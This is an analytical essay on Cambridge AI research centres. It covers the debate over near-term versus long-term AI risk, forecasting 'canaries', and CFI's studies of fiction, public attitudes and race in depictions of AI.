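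A count also cannot show what would have happened without the partnership. CSER already had Avin, Belfield and its links with Oxford and OpenAI, so it could probably have taken part in the large reports on malicious uses and verifiable claims without CFI. CFI made more difference where it supplied people with expertise that CSER lacked. Cave brought experience of diplomacy to the paper on races, Whittlestone worked on cooperation with China and on the release of risky research, and Hernández-Orallo brought the methods for measuring AI systems that CSER's safety researchers used in their joint papers with him.

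## The proposal to join near-term and long-term concerns

CFI's founders promised to study both the near-term and the long-term effects of AI. In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, a two-page article published in January 2019, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh argued for combining the two. *Nature Machine Intelligence*, then a new journal, had invited them to write it, according to CSER. They thought researchers on each side were wrong to see the two sets of problems as unconnected, and that each side could benefit from the other's work.

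People concerned with near-term and long-term AI issues had been arguing for some years. Baum (2016) reported in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that many people in AI had reacted badly to warnings about superintelligence from Bostrom, Elon Musk and others. Kate Crawford, a principal researcher at Microsoft, for example, called the subject "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today". Some people working on long-term risk were equally dismissive of present-day concerns, because they thought a possible catastrophe mattered far more than anything AI was already doing.

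Seth Baum, of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, had already tried to reconcile the two sides in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence* (2018). He called them "presentists" and "futurists" and proposed a different dividing line, between people who develop AI out of intellectual interest and people who want it to benefit society. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh argued from links between the near-term and long-term problems, rather than regrouping the people who work on them.

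### The argument of the bridging paper

In Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's account, it is fairly clear who is involved in a near-term problem and what is at stake, whereas long-term problems are less certain. Their long-term examples are large-scale job losses, AI with broad superhuman abilities that people might be unable to control, and the place of humanity in a world of intelligent machines. The case for connecting the two rests on four premises:

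1. **Technical choices can last.** If today's machine learning leads to much more capable AI, features that developers build in now will matter more later. One example is explainability, the extent to which people can understand a system's decisions. If regulators required it, more money would go into transparent systems, and developers might neglect methods that are powerful but opaque.
2. **People can prepare for some later changes now.** A government that expects self-driving lorries can plan to retrain the drivers before they lose their jobs.
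3. **Rules and institutions outlast the problems that prompted them.** A firm international rule that only a human may decide to kill could push military AI towards helping soldiers rather than replacing them.
4. **Methods are useful in the other direction too.** Long-term researchers have experience of forecasting and of planning for different contingencies, which near-term researchers could use.

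The first three premises give long-term researchers reasons to care about present policy, and the fourth gives near-term researchers a reason to listen to long-term researchers. If these premises are right, one centre with both kinds of researcher has an advantage over two centres with one kind each. The article is therefore a defence of CFI's own design.

The first premise has mostly proved correct. The general-purpose language models of the 2020s grew out of the deep learning (machine learning with many-layered neural networks) that researchers were already using in 2019. The example given for the premise has proved less accurate, because developers did not give up powerful but opaque methods, and the most capable systems are still neural networks whose decisions nobody can fully explain.

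Even if all four premises are true, they show only that some near-term work will have long-term effects. They don't establish which work will, or how its effects compare with those of studying the long-term dangers directly. Someone deciding what to do with a career, or a donor with a fixed budget, needs some idea of both.

### From one divide to four dimensions

A year later, Carina Prunkl, a philosopher at Bostrom's institute in Oxford, and CFI's Whittlestone found fault with the terms themselves. In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (2020), they compared how writers had defined the two kinds of concern and found that people used each label for several things at once. Miles Brundage, for example, had defined near-term issues by when they arise but long-term issues by how advanced the AI is. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh had mixed time with certainty, because their long-term concerns were both later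 and less certain.

Prunkl and Whittlestone replaced the single divide with four dimensions:

- **Capabilities:** whether a researcher studies current AI systems or much more advanced ones
- **Impacts:** whether the effects are immediate or much further in the future
- **Certainty:** whether the effects are well understood or speculative
- **Extremity:** whether the researcher studies effects of every size or gives priority to very large ones

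Each dimension is a scale with many points between the extremes. The first two are both about time, and people often confuse them. The last two help explain why researchers choose one problem over another.

The table applies the four dimensions to two familiar concerns. Under the old labels, the first is near-term and the second long-term.

| Dimension | Biased software that helps decide who gets a job or a loan | A superhuman AI that people cannot control |
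|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Systems already in use | Systems more advanced than today's |
| Impacts | Immediate, but possibly lasting for generations | Later, and possibly permanent |
| Certainty | High for harm to individuals, much lower for lasting effects on society | Low |
| Extremity | From one unfair refusal to lasting inequality across a society | Up to human extinction |

The two concerns involve clearly different capabilities, but their impacts overlap. Software in use today could worsen inequality in ways that later generations can't easily undo. Somebody who cares most about the distant future therefore has a reason to study bias, though the label "near-term" obscures that reason. The table also separates two claims about bias that people often make together. There is good evidence that biased software harms individuals, but the idea that it could entrench a society's inequalities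 is much more speculative.

Prunkl and Whittlestone thought researchers had neglected the long-term effects of current or slightly better AI, and both worked mainly on them. They also classified some research groups by how advanced the AI they studied was and how soon its effects would occur. The AI Now Institute in New York studied the immediate effects of current systems, while the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford studied mostly the long-term effects of both current and advanced systems. CFI covered a much wider range than either.

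Prunkl and Whittlestone give a 2016 dispute as their example of a wasted argument. Oren Etzioni, an AI researcher, answered Bostrom's warnings with a survey in which experts did not expect superhuman AI soon. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom had never assumed it would come soon. According to Prunkl and Whittlestone, Etzioni and Bostrom really disagreed about whether it was important, or even possible, to do useful work on the problem so early.

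The four dimensions make such disagreements easier to find but do not settle them. The most extreme dangers tend to be among the least certain, so a researcher often has to choose between more extreme dangers and more certain ones. The machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, where nobody has yet set foot. Others give priority to the same dangers because so much would be at stake.

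Moral beliefs also affect research priorities. A person who thinks we owe most to the worst-off will probably study AI and social justice, regardless of the forecasts. Prunkl and Whittlestone asked researchers to state such assumptions openly, define "near-term" and "long-term" precisely, and find out why others have different priorities.

### Agreement on policy without agreement on reasons

In *Bridging the Gap* (2021), Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas looked for a way to act while those deeper disagreements remain. They examined the supposed gulf between the two communities and proposed an "incompletely theorized agreement". The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein had used the phrase to describe how judges often agree on how to decide a case although they hold different theories of the law. Stix and Maas wanted people in AI policy to cooperate in the same way.

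People can support the same AI law even if they never agree on which danger matters more. For example, one supporter of a law requiring independent audits of AI systems may want auditors to find out whether a hiring program discriminates, while another may hope that auditors will gain skills and legal powers that society will need when AI becomes more dangerous.

Such an agreement works best when a decision is urgent and the people involved are unlikely to settle their deeper differences in time. Stix and Maas called it a stopgap, and they were frank about its weaknesses:

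- It can break down suddenly when a new question arises on which the partners' reasons lead to different answers. The supporters of the audit law, for instance, might fall out over what the auditors should test first.
- Anyone who proposes it has already assumed that AI policy is urgent and that the underlying debate will not end soon. A critic could reject either assumption.
- If the wording is careless, the partners may not have agreed on any particular policy, and the result is one more vague statement of principles.

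The method also works better for passing laws than for dividing budgets. Two people can vote for the same law for different reasons, but a grant that pays for research on bias cannot also pay for research on losing control of AI, unless one project serves both purposes. Much of the quarrel between the two communities is about money and attention, and more for one side can mean less for the other.

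### Advances short of human-level AI

Whittlestone looked for projects that would serve both purposes. In August 2019 the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports work meant to improve the distant future, gave her $75,080 through CFI for a year's salary. This was nearly a fifth of the $415,697 that the fund gave to 13 recipients in that round, according to EA Funds' *August 2019* (2019).

In her application, Whittlestone described two ways a present problem could have extreme consequences later. It might cause them directly, for example if automated surveillance helps a government become authoritarian, or it might leave a society less able to deal with other threats, for example if disinformation makes it harder for people to reach sensible decisions together. Her account is more precise than the bridging paper's because it makes causal claims that other researchers can examine. Whittlestone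 also planned to spend about 30% of her time learning machine learning.

The work led to her project on "intermediate" advances at the two Cambridge centres. According to the Trust & Technology Initiative's page on the project, the plan for the first six to twelve months was to write a research agenda and find methods that combine deep technical knowledge with the views of many kinds of people.

*Why the AI impacts ecosystem must move beyond 'near-term' and 'long-term'*, an essay from the Trust & Technology Initiative, argues that research on current AI tends to follow mistakes that have already happened. For example, racial bias in software for parole decisions received wide attention only after journalists exposed it. The essay also argues that research on human-level AI is so abstract that it gives little guidance on what to do today.

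Early on, nobody can predict what a technology will do, and by the time its effects are clear it is often too late to change them. Scholars of technology call this the Collingridge dilemma. The essay recommends looking 5 to 15 years ahead, at effects that are close enough to study but not yet entrenched. It cites nothing later than 2020, so that period began around 2025.

### Artificial canaries

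In *Artificial Canaries* (2021), Cremer and Whittlestone proposed a method for this kind of research. Carla Zoe Cremer worked at Bostrom's institute, and Whittlestone by then listed CSER as her affiliation. Coal miners once took canaries underground because the birds fell ill from bad air before people did. An artificial canary is an early technical advance that warns of a much larger change.

Forecasting was also divided between near-term and long-term concerns. In surveys, experts guessed when machines would match people at every task, but their answers varied widely and the surveys did not show why. Other researchers tracked progress in AI from month to month without asking which advances mattered most for society. Cremer and Whittlestone designed a three-step method to connect these measurements of current progress with the arrival of human-level AI.

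To collect milestones, the organisers choose an event, such as the use of AI to manipulate an election, and ask experts what would have to happen first. The experts should come from different fields. For an event as broad as human-level AI, they should include psychologists, philosophers and specialists in animal minds as well as computer scientists. The organisers should ask each expert only about what that person knows. A machine-learning researcher can say what current methods fail to do, and a developmental psychologist can say which human abilities machines lack. The organisers then turn these gaps into milestones. Cremer and Whittlestone suggest interviewing a few people in depth, then surveying many more to check the list.

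The experts draw a diagram in which each milestone is a point, and an arrow from A to B means that progress on A makes further progress on B possible. Each person can draw a separate diagram before the group discusses them and agrees on a shared one. This makes assumptions explicit and helps two experts who disagree find the arrow they disagree about.

The organisers choose canaries by looking for points with many arrows leading out of them, because progress there would make many other advances possible. They also look for bottlenecks, which are single advances that an important later step depends on.

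Suppose that experts on election manipulation name three milestones: detecting the emotion in text, holding a long and engaging conversation, and working out what would persuade a particular voter. If they think the first would help with both of the others, it becomes a canary. Cremer and Whittlestone give a similar example, in which better software for detecting emotion is an early sign of more engaging social-media bots. Regulators could then watch that research or restrict access to it before anybody uses the bots in a campaign.

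Cremer and Whittlestone also wanted ordinary citizens to use the warnings. They thought a few companies, governments and defence agencies made most of the decisions about AI, and the people affected knew too little to object in time. A canary would give a citizens' jury something specific to discuss while its decision could still make a difference. They pointed to Taiwan, which had held successful open consultations on complicated technology policy. This democratic aim is closer to the concerns of AI ethics than to most earlier forecasting of advanced AI.

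Cremer and Whittlestone called the method a prototype and illustrated it with two examples, election manipulation and human-level AI. They used their own suggestions rather than an expert panel's, so the examples show how the method would work but not whether its warnings would be reliable. The method was still a proposal when they reissued the paper as a chapter of *An Anthology of Global Risk* (2024).

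Language models have shown a possible weakness in this approach. Cremer and Whittlestone assumed that abilities arrive in sequence, with some unlocking others, and hoped that this would leave time to react. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (2023), a history of research on AI and existential risk by Burden, Sam Clarke and Whittlestone, describes a different pattern. After training on a huge amount of text, a single model could summarise, do sums, write poetry and hold conversations, without separate training for each task. If many milestones are reached together, the first gives little warning of the rest. A diagram might still help if its canaries were the causes of general improvement, such as more computing power or better training methods.

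Governments could also monitor AI without an agreed diagram. AI:FAR's publication list includes a 2021 paper by Whittlestone and Jack Clark on why and how governments should monitor AI development.

### Criticism from the existential-risk side

Whittlestone's grant also led to the most detailed criticism of the bridging paper. Oliver Habryka, one of the Long-Term Future Fund's managers, was less enthusiastic about the grant than some of his colleagues. He liked Whittlestone's independent thinking but had doubts about CFI, which would receive the money. He therefore reviewed the paper, which the directors of CFI and CSER had written, and included his review in the fund's public account of that grant round.

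Habryka's first objection was to how Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh defined long-term concerns. Their definition put job losses in the same class as uncontrollable superhuman AI, though the stakes differ enormously, and their detailed examples were of the less serious problems. Max Tegmark, whom they cited as a long-term thinker, had classed unemployment as a short-term issue. Habryka thought the paper would mislead readers about what worried people like Bostrom.

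He also thought the policy examples were weak. He argued that nobody knew how to define explainability well enough to put it into law, so a rule requiring it would either have no effect or antagonise the people who build AI. He quoted Bostrom on weapons, who doubted that much would change if a bored young man had to press a button each time an instruction to fire appeared on a screen.

His last two objections were more fundamental. He feared that linking long-term safety to unemployment, which already divided people politically, would make later cooperation harder. He also thought near-term and long-term problems required different kinds of thinking, much as physics and architecture do although both deal with physical objects. He argued that almost anything might affect humanity's survival, but that a person who wants to protect it should look for the actions with the largest effects.

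Habryka extended the criticism to both Cambridge centres and worried that their attempts to resolve the dispute might do more harm than good. He admitted that one article was not enough to justify such a broad judgement. He also saw some value in the centres because they gave researchers such as Whittlestone and Avin the freedom to explore.

Whittlestone thanked the fund in a brief public reply. She thought some of the differences were fundamental but many might come from poor communication, and she accepted that both centres could do more to explain their goals to people in Habryka's community. She offered to discuss this further and said she might write a separate response on whether bridging the two fields was useful.

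Her paper with Prunkl, published about six months later, answers part of the criticism, whether or not she intended it to. It uses separate scales for capabilities and extremity, so unemployment and extinction don't have to be in the same class. This also implies that Habryka's objection to the definition in the bridging paper had some merit.

Later events partly support Habryka on explainability. The European Union's strictest duties for general-purpose models rely on testing, incident reports and a threshold of computing power, all of which are easier to check than whether a person can understand a model's reasoning. But Habryka started from the much broader view that governments could not yet make any good AI regulation, and the failure of one example doesn't establish that. His criticism of the weapons rule also doesn't refute the bridging paper's third premise, that early rules have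 lasting effects.

His demand for the largest effects is harder to answer. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh had shown that present and future problems are connected, but they had no method for comparing the importance of the connections. Whittlestone's two causal routes suggest where to look for important connections, but they don't include an estimate of how much a project on disinformation, for example, would reduce the risk of catastrophe.

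In 2021 two other people who advised donors, Nuño Sempere and a reviewer who writes as Larks, similarly judged that many of CSER's researchers were not focused on the long term. This complaint matters more for CSER than it would for CFI, because existential risk is CSER's stated purpose, whereas CFI had promised breadth from the start. How serious it is also depends on what "long-term" means. A CSER researcher who studies present-day farming or disease may be working on a route to global collapse, or may simply be doing good work on those subjects, and readers can't tell which from the topic alone.

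### Criticism from AI ethics

Critics on the other side thought that long-term risk already received too much attention. The dispute became much more public in 2023, when the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, then said in a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

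Sætra and Danaher (2023) described the outrage of some people in AI ethics, and named Timnit Gebru, Safiya Umoja Noble, Emily Bender, Meredith Whittaker and Deb Raji among the critics. They recommended separating the question of how serious a particular risk is from the question of who gains when people talk about it, which the argument had confused. They warned that society may otherwise manage neither the short-term nor the long-term risks properly.

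In 2024 Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres took the second question further, tracing the ambition to build artificial general intelligence to a group of ideologies with roots in twentieth-century eugenics. In their view, companies talk of safety and benefiting humanity to avoid responsibility for systems that harm marginalised people and concentrate power. They added that nobody can test a system for safety if its makers cannot define what it is supposed to do, and urged researchers to build AI for specific tasks. On this view, bringing the two communities together lends respectability to a project that researchers should abandon.

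AlgorithmWatch, a European non-profit that investigates automated decision-making, made a more moderate case. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) said the organisation takes long-term risks seriously. But they objected to longtermism, by which they meant the idea that effects on the far future should dominate present decisions, and to the calculations behind it.

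The calculation multiplies the size of a possible outcome by its probability. If an action has a 1% chance of saving a trillion future lives, it counts as saving ten billion, which is more than everyone now alive. Almost no present injustice would count for as much. Loi and colleagues pointed out that the probability is usually someone's personal estimate for an event that has never happened, so the answer looks far more exact than it is. They also argued that human rights and dignity are not quantities that a large enough benefit elsewhere can outweigh.

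They also criticized the funding of AI-safety research, which they put at $336 million from Open Philanthropy, a large American foundation. They argued that concern about a distant catastrophe suits AI companies because it does not threaten their current business. This criticism applies only partly to the Cambridge work. AI:FAR took money from donors concerned with existential risk, but CFI's core grant did not come from them, and in Whittlestone's case a longtermist fund paid for research on problems such as disinformation, which AI ethics also studies.

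Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh did not rely on the calculation either. Loi and colleagues describe a chain of events that would fit well in the bridging paper, in which human rights violations weaken democracy, a weaker democracy finds it harder to coordinate, and a society that cannot coordinate fails to deal with threats to its existence. They complain that longtermists neglect this chain because it is hard to model. Whittlestone had given almost the same reason for studying disinformation.

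### Whether the divide has narrowed

The two communities now have more of their subject matter in common because of general-purpose language models. In 2019, people concerned with near-term harms typically studied narrow programs that scored loan applicants or recognised faces, while those concerned with long-term risks typically considered hypothetical systems. Burden and colleagues describe how deep learning led researchers on existential risk to do more experiments, after years of largely theoretical work. The models these researchers study are often biased as well as surprisingly general, so someone testing for discrimination and someone looking for early signs of dangerous behaviour may be examining the same product.

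AI:FAR's publications include work on both near-term and long-term concerns. It lists a 2023 paper on the harms of increasingly "agentic" systems, which pursue goals with less human direction. John Burden co-wrote the paper, which was presented at the main academic conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing. In 2025 Ó hÉigeartaigh published an article on what could cause human extinction and how likely it is, while Burden and five colleagues wrote about how human supervision of AI can fail and who is then legally and morally responsible. These publications are evidence that one programme can do both kinds of work. They are weaker evidence about the wider field, because AI:FAR has wanted to combine the two for years.

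AlgorithmWatch's position is a better test because the organisation is outside the risk community and has no reason to flatter that community. Loi and colleagues accept that long-term risks deserve attention and that each kind of research could in theory inform the other, which is close to what Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in 2019. But they also write that the two perspectives remain "structurally at odds", and will stay so as long as longtermists give overwhelming weight to preventing unlikely extinctions.

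Habryka wanted researchers to rank problems by how much is at stake for the future of humanity, and he complained that the bridging paper blurred this ranking. Loi and colleagues reject the ranking because it lets one concern override all the others. Both can accept that present and future problems are connected, but they disagree about which should come first when money and attention are limited. The bridging paper offers no rule for deciding this.

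## Stories about AI and what the public expects of it

Both sides in the dispute over near-term and long-term risk care about what the public hears, and many people first hear about AI from fiction. British newspapers often illustrate articles on AI safety with the Terminator, the killer robot of the 1984 film. Researchers at CFI have studied fiction about AI since 2017. They believe stories influence which machines people build, how governments regulate them and whether the public trusts them.

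The work began with the AI Narratives project, which CFI ran with the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science. The Society had recently asked groups of the public about machine learning and wanted to follow up questions those conversations had raised. Sarah Dillon, a literary scholar from Cambridge's English faculty, led the project, and Kanta Dihal was its postdoctoral researcher. Stephen Cave, who also took part, made a similar argument about political language in his paper with Ó hÉigeartaigh on talk of an AI race. Between May 2017 and May 2018 the organisers held four workshops for more than 150 people, including computer scientists, historians, film scholars, journalists and politicians.

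### How a story might affect a technology

The team set out its conclusions in the Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter* (2018). They used "narratives" to mean both fiction, such as *Blade Runner*, and non-fiction, such as a company's advertisement or a scientist's forecast.

Hopeful stories can lead people to expect too much of AI. If the technology then falls short, they may lose confidence in it and in those who promoted it. Funders may also put too much money into the fields that the stories make prominent and neglect others. Frightening stories can lead people to refuse useful technology, and can distract them from less dramatic problems that already exist, such as biased software. Politicians may then regulate the wrong thing, either because they share the public's mistaken beliefs or because they want to respond to them. The team also suspected that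 stories affect who goes to work in AI, since few of the influential ones are written with women or people of colour in mind.

To support this, the organisers asked scientists and others who had been through earlier controversies what they remembered. In 1954 Lewis Strauss, the head of America's atomic energy agency, promised electricity "too cheap to meter", and people were still citing it as an inflated claim decades later. Genetically modified crops became a focus for anger about global corporations and the legacy of colonialism, which had little to do with whether the food was safe. Climate scientists found that the public understood words like "uncertainty" differently from them. Fear was sometimes useful, and some participants thought it had helped the nuclear industry take safety seriously.

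These cases show that public expectations can matter a great deal, but they are much weaker evidence that fiction creates those expectations. Strauss was an official making a forecast, and people feared nuclear power partly because of Hiroshima and Chernobyl.

The team found the same features repeatedly in English-language stories about AI. The machines usually have human bodies, often exaggeratedly male or female ones, and the future is either wonderful or terrible. Film-makers have practical reasons for both. They need parts for actors, audiences want conflict, and studios prefer to pay for films that resemble earlier successes. One contributor analysed more than 100,000 film subtitles and found that control, or the loss of it, was a recurring motif in films about AI.

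The team thought that controlling the stories was neither possible nor desirable. They asked scientists to be open about uncertainty, and they wanted a wider range of storytellers and more public discussions like the Royal Society's.

Their complaint that popular stories dwell on things "decades if not centuries away" is now out of date. Companies have since built general-purpose systems that converse, write software and work unsupervised for hours, and governments as well as screenwriters now discuss losing control of AI. Even in 2018 the complaint was hard to reconcile with the work of AI:FAR's researchers, who were seriously studying some of those distant dangers.

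### Four hopes and four fears

In *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality*, Cave and Dihal (2019) sorted the ideas in 300 works of fiction and non-fiction into four hopes, each with a matching fear. The hopes build on one another. People want to stay alive, then to be free of work, then to enjoy their free time, and finally to have the power to defend this comfortable life. Whether a hope turns into its fear depends largely on whether people or machines are in control.

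| Hope | Fear | A story that contains both |
|---|---|---|
| **Immortality:** AI gives people much longer lives | **Inhumanity:** they lose their identity and become more like machines | The legend of Descartes's clockwork daughter |
| **Ease:** AI frees people from work | **Obsolescence:** nobody needs them any more | *WALL-E* (2008), in which machines do everything and leave people with nothing to do |
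| **Gratification:** AI satisfies people's desires, including the desire for company | **Alienation:** people no longer want or need one another | "The Sandman" (1816) by E. T. A. Hoffmann, whose hero falls in love with an automaton |
| **Dominance:** AI gives its owners power over their enemies | **Uprising:** the machines turn on their owners | *The Terminator* (1984), in which a defence network attacks humanity |

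The least familiar of these is about the philosopher René Descartes, whose daughter Francine died of scarlet fever at the age of five. *The automaton chronicles* (Cave and Dihal, 2018) retells the legend that he had a mechanical copy of her made and took it on a voyage to Sweden. When sailors opened its case, it sat up to greet them, and they threw it overboard. The story is probably untrue, but its two halves fit the first pair well, because the father tries to undo a death and the sailors see only something unnatural.

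Cave and Dihal think the hopes are unstable because people want machines that are "superhuman in capacity, but subhuman in status". A perfect servant or soldier needs intelligence and some ability to act alone, and a machine with both might stop obeying. This is a persuasive reading of *The Terminator*, but it explains less about "The Sandman", where the automaton has no will of its own and the danger comes from what the hero imagines about her.

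The scheme sorts stories about AI and is based on English-language Western ones. It has no separate category for biased decisions or the loss of privacy, two of the main subjects of AI ethics.

### What the British public expected

Cave, Coughlan and Dihal asked 1,078 people in Britain about all eight ideas for *Scary Robots* (2019). The respondents came from an online panel of more than 20,000 people that the market-research company GfK managed for the BBC, where Kate Coughlan worked. The researchers weighted the answers to match the British population.

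Of these, 85% said they had heard of AI, and only they answered the remaining questions. The researchers first asked them how they would describe AI to a friend. Of the 622 who answered, 25% mentioned robots and 42% described computers doing something like thinking or learning, which was better than the researchers had expected. A few dozen wrote little more than "scary" or "creepy".

The respondents then read a short definition of AI and eight scenarios in random order, without being told which were hopes and which were fears. For each scenario, they said whether they had come across the idea before. They also rated how they felt about it, from 1 (concerned) to 10 (excited), and how likely it was to come true, also from 1 to 10. The table counts only scores of 1 to 3 and 8 to 10 on each scale.

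| Scenario | Had heard of it | Excited | Concerned | Likely | Unlikely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ease | 53% | 29% | 13% | 48% | 5% |
| Immortality | 19% | 25% | 21% | 19% | 28% |
| Gratification | 16% | 11% | 30% | 18% | 26% |
| Dominance | 30% | 17% | 34% | 42% | 7% |
| Obsolescence | 55% | 8% | 51% | 35% | 12% |
| Inhumanity | 13% | 8% | 38% | 12% | 30% |
| Alienation | 20% | 8% | 51% | 18% | 25% |
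| Uprising | 44% | 7% | 45% | 30% | 16% |

Only ease and immortality excited more people than they worried. The reverse was true of the other two hopes, better weapons for one's own country and a machine that is the perfect friend. Cave and colleagues took this as support for pairing hopes with fears. Respondents seemed to notice the darker possibility even when the description was cheerful.

The researchers overstated some of these findings. They wrote that most respondents thought four of the scenarios likely, but by the researchers' own count, none of the eight reached 50%. They also concluded that a majority saw drawbacks even in the hopeful visions, but only 30% were concerned about the perfect friend and 34% about better weapons. For both, most people gave scores in the middle or at the other end of the scale.

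Wording also affected the results. In the ease scenario, computers merely did more tasks for us, while in the immortality scenario we lived forever, which helps explain why more people believed the first. The obsolescence scenario mentioned relationships and socialising as well as jobs, an oversight the researchers acknowledged, so it overlapped with the alienation scenario.

The survey also asked people whether they could influence how AI develops, and 61.8% said they could not. Many older respondents thought nobody would listen to them. Others believed that technology advances whatever anyone does, or lacked the expertise to take part. Nearly 30% said that nobody had asked for their views or wanted them. "Who is going to ask me?" one wrote. Some blamed companies, and others thought governments were too weak to restrain them.

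These answers are probably the most useful in the survey, because they suggest a cause of anxiety that has little to do with films. Someone with a realistic picture of AI can still be uneasy about a powerful industry that never consults the public, and better stories would do little to reassure them.

Newer polls have had similar results. In the Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI* (2025), a British survey, 72% said that laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62% two years earlier. The institute thought too much research treated AI as a single thing, so it asked about particular uses. It found that some uses raised distinct concerns among people with low incomes, few digital skills or minority ethnic backgrounds. Someone who fears AI in general may still welcome a program that reads cancer scans, which a survey like *Scary Robots* cannot detect.

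In the United States, Pew Research Center surveys found that the share of people who felt more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 37% in 2021 to 50% in 2025, even though millions of people started using chatbots over the same period. Some of the British answers are also out of date. Only 18% thought the perfect friend was likely, but companies now sell AI companions to many customers.

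### Why so many robots are white

In a short passage on race in the 2018 report, the team noted that stock pictures of robots tend to show a white plastic man with European features. Cave and Dihal (2020) developed this observation into a full argument in *The Whiteness of AI*. They claim that people in the English-speaking West usually imagine intelligent machines as both white in colour and White in ethnicity.

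They first had to show that a machine can have a race. They relied on experiments by Christoph Bartneck and colleagues, who coloured pictures of a small humanoid robot to match the skin of Black and White people and asked viewers to name its race. Between 53% and 70% gave the race that matched the colour, while 7% to 20% said the question did not apply. In related experiments, participants played a video game in which they had to shoot only armed figures. Their bias against robots coloured to look Black was similar to the bias earlier players had shown against Black people.

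For the claim that most such machines are White, Cave and Dihal looked at four kinds of example:

- **Robots:** Sophia, a talking robot to which Saudi Arabia gave citizenship in 2017, has a White woman's face.
- **Voice assistants:** A former Apple employee recalled asking why the team working on Siri's speech recognition was not covering African American English. The boss replied that Apple's products were for the "premium market".
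- **Stock pictures:** In two Google image searches in April 2020, nearly all the human-like machines were white in colour or had White features.
- **Film and television:** White actors played the Terminator, RoboCop and the androids of *Blade Runner*, and voiced the computers in *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *Her*.

The simplest explanation is that White designers and film-makers unthinkingly make machines in their own image. Cave and Dihal accept this in part, but point out that the same industries often gave aliens the features of other races. Ming the Merciless, the villain of *Flash Gordon*, for example, is an East Asian stereotype. They conclude that portraying machines as White is a choice, even if not a deliberate one.

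Their main explanation is that people expect AI to have qualities that their culture associates with White people. For centuries Europeans used claims of superior intelligence to justify colonial rule, and White men kept the professions largely to themselves. People in a culture with this history will therefore imagine a White machine when asked to picture one that is clever, does a lawyer's job and might overpower humanity. They also propose that a White robot servant suits a fantasy of a life of leisure without the people of colour who now do much of the cleaning and caring.

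Cave and Dihal expect three harms. The pictures may strengthen the association between Whiteness and intelligence, and so affect who applies for jobs in AI and who gets them. They may also give machines a higher standing than the marginalised people those machines make decisions about. Dihal told the University of Cambridge that cultural depictions encourage the belief that AI is less fallible than humans, which could be dangerous for people who are not White. Finally, the pictures may direct concern towards White professionals who could lose their jobs, though others are likely to suffer more.

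*The White of the AI* (2021), an article in Quillette, a magazine often hostile to academic work on race, rejects the whole approach. It argues that AI is essentially the automation of mathematics and logic, and has nothing to do with White oppression. This largely fails to address Cave and Dihal's work, which is about how people picture AI, since a method can be neutral even when its advertising is not. The objection would be a fair reply to anyone who inferred from the pictures that the mathematics is racist.

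The philosopher Shelley Park was more sympathetic. In *More than Skin Deep*, Park (2021) argued that race in AI needs studying together with gender and other variables, and that machines can be White in many different ways. A seductive female android, for example, conveys something different from a bodybuilder with a gun. In *Race and AI*, Cave and Dihal (2021) replied that this variety does not amount to diversity, because White people and White-looking machines get a broad range of roles, from lover to tyrant, while people of colour get a narrow set of stereotypes.

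The argument also has weaknesses that are visible without any theory. Two searches on one day make a small sample, and manufacturers sell many household machines in white plastic for reasons that may have nothing to do with race. Robotics researchers whom Cave and Dihal quote say that most lifelike androids look "Asian or Caucasian", which is a different pattern from Whiteness alone. Hollywood gives most leading parts to White actors, but Cave and Dihal do not compare the robots with the human characters in the same films. Without that comparison, their main explanation is hard to distinguish from the simple one they reject as insufficient.

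They acknowledged this, calling their methods interpretive and writing that all three explanations, and the harms, needed further investigation. There is good evidence that people transfer racial prejudice to robots, but none yet that pictures of White robots affect hiring or automated decisions.

### Stories from other countries

The early work covered only the English-speaking West. From 2018 to 2022 CFI ran a second project, Global AI Narratives, led by Dihal, to find out how people elsewhere imagine AI. According to the Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Global AI Narratives*, CFI planned ten regional workshops of scholars, artists and communicators, each leading to a report for policymakers and the media. The foundation and an ethics unit of the AI company DeepMind each gave about £175,000, and the Leverhulme core grant paid for part of the project.

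The Centre's *Global AI Narratives* describes a method in which Cambridge would invite scholars in each region to present their own cultures' stories, instead of studying those stories from England. This was sensible, because few people in Cambridge could have read the stories in their original languages. But it also made the results hard to compare, because the groups didn't all ask the same questions or study the same kinds of material.

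The project ended with *Imagining AI* (2023), a book edited by Cave and Dihal. It begins by comparing what "AI" means in different languages and has chapters on countries across Europe, the Americas, Africa and Asia.

Japan is usually contrasted with the English-speaking world. The Royal Society's *Why portrayals and perceptions of AI matter* (2018), which announced the first report, uses the Terminator to represent the West and Doraemon, a blue robot cat who helps a schoolboy, to represent Japan. Mighty Atom, known in English as Astro Boy, was the friendly robot hero of a comic that ran from 1952 to 1968. Robots in Japanese stories usually have bodies too, but writers more often make them friends or tools than slaves, so they have less reason to revolt.

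China has one of the oldest stories about an artificial person. In the *Liezi*, a Daoist classic, a craftsman named Yan Shi brings King Mu a figure that walks, sings and winks at the king's concubines. The king is furious until Yan Shi takes the figure apart and shows that it is made of leather, wood, glue and paint. He then marvels that human skill can rival nature's. In the medieval European stories that Cave and Dihal describe, by contrast, a scholar who builds a talking bronze head usually sees it destroyed, and the moral is that he should not have tried to build it.

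Such contrasts can easily be exaggerated. English-speaking children also grow up with lovable machines such as WALL-E and C-3PO, and some Japanese comics and films are full of violent ones. Comparing Doraemon with the Terminator means comparing a children's character with the villain of an adult thriller. Japan and the English-speaking world may differ less in the stories they have than in which ones their newspapers and advertisers repeat.

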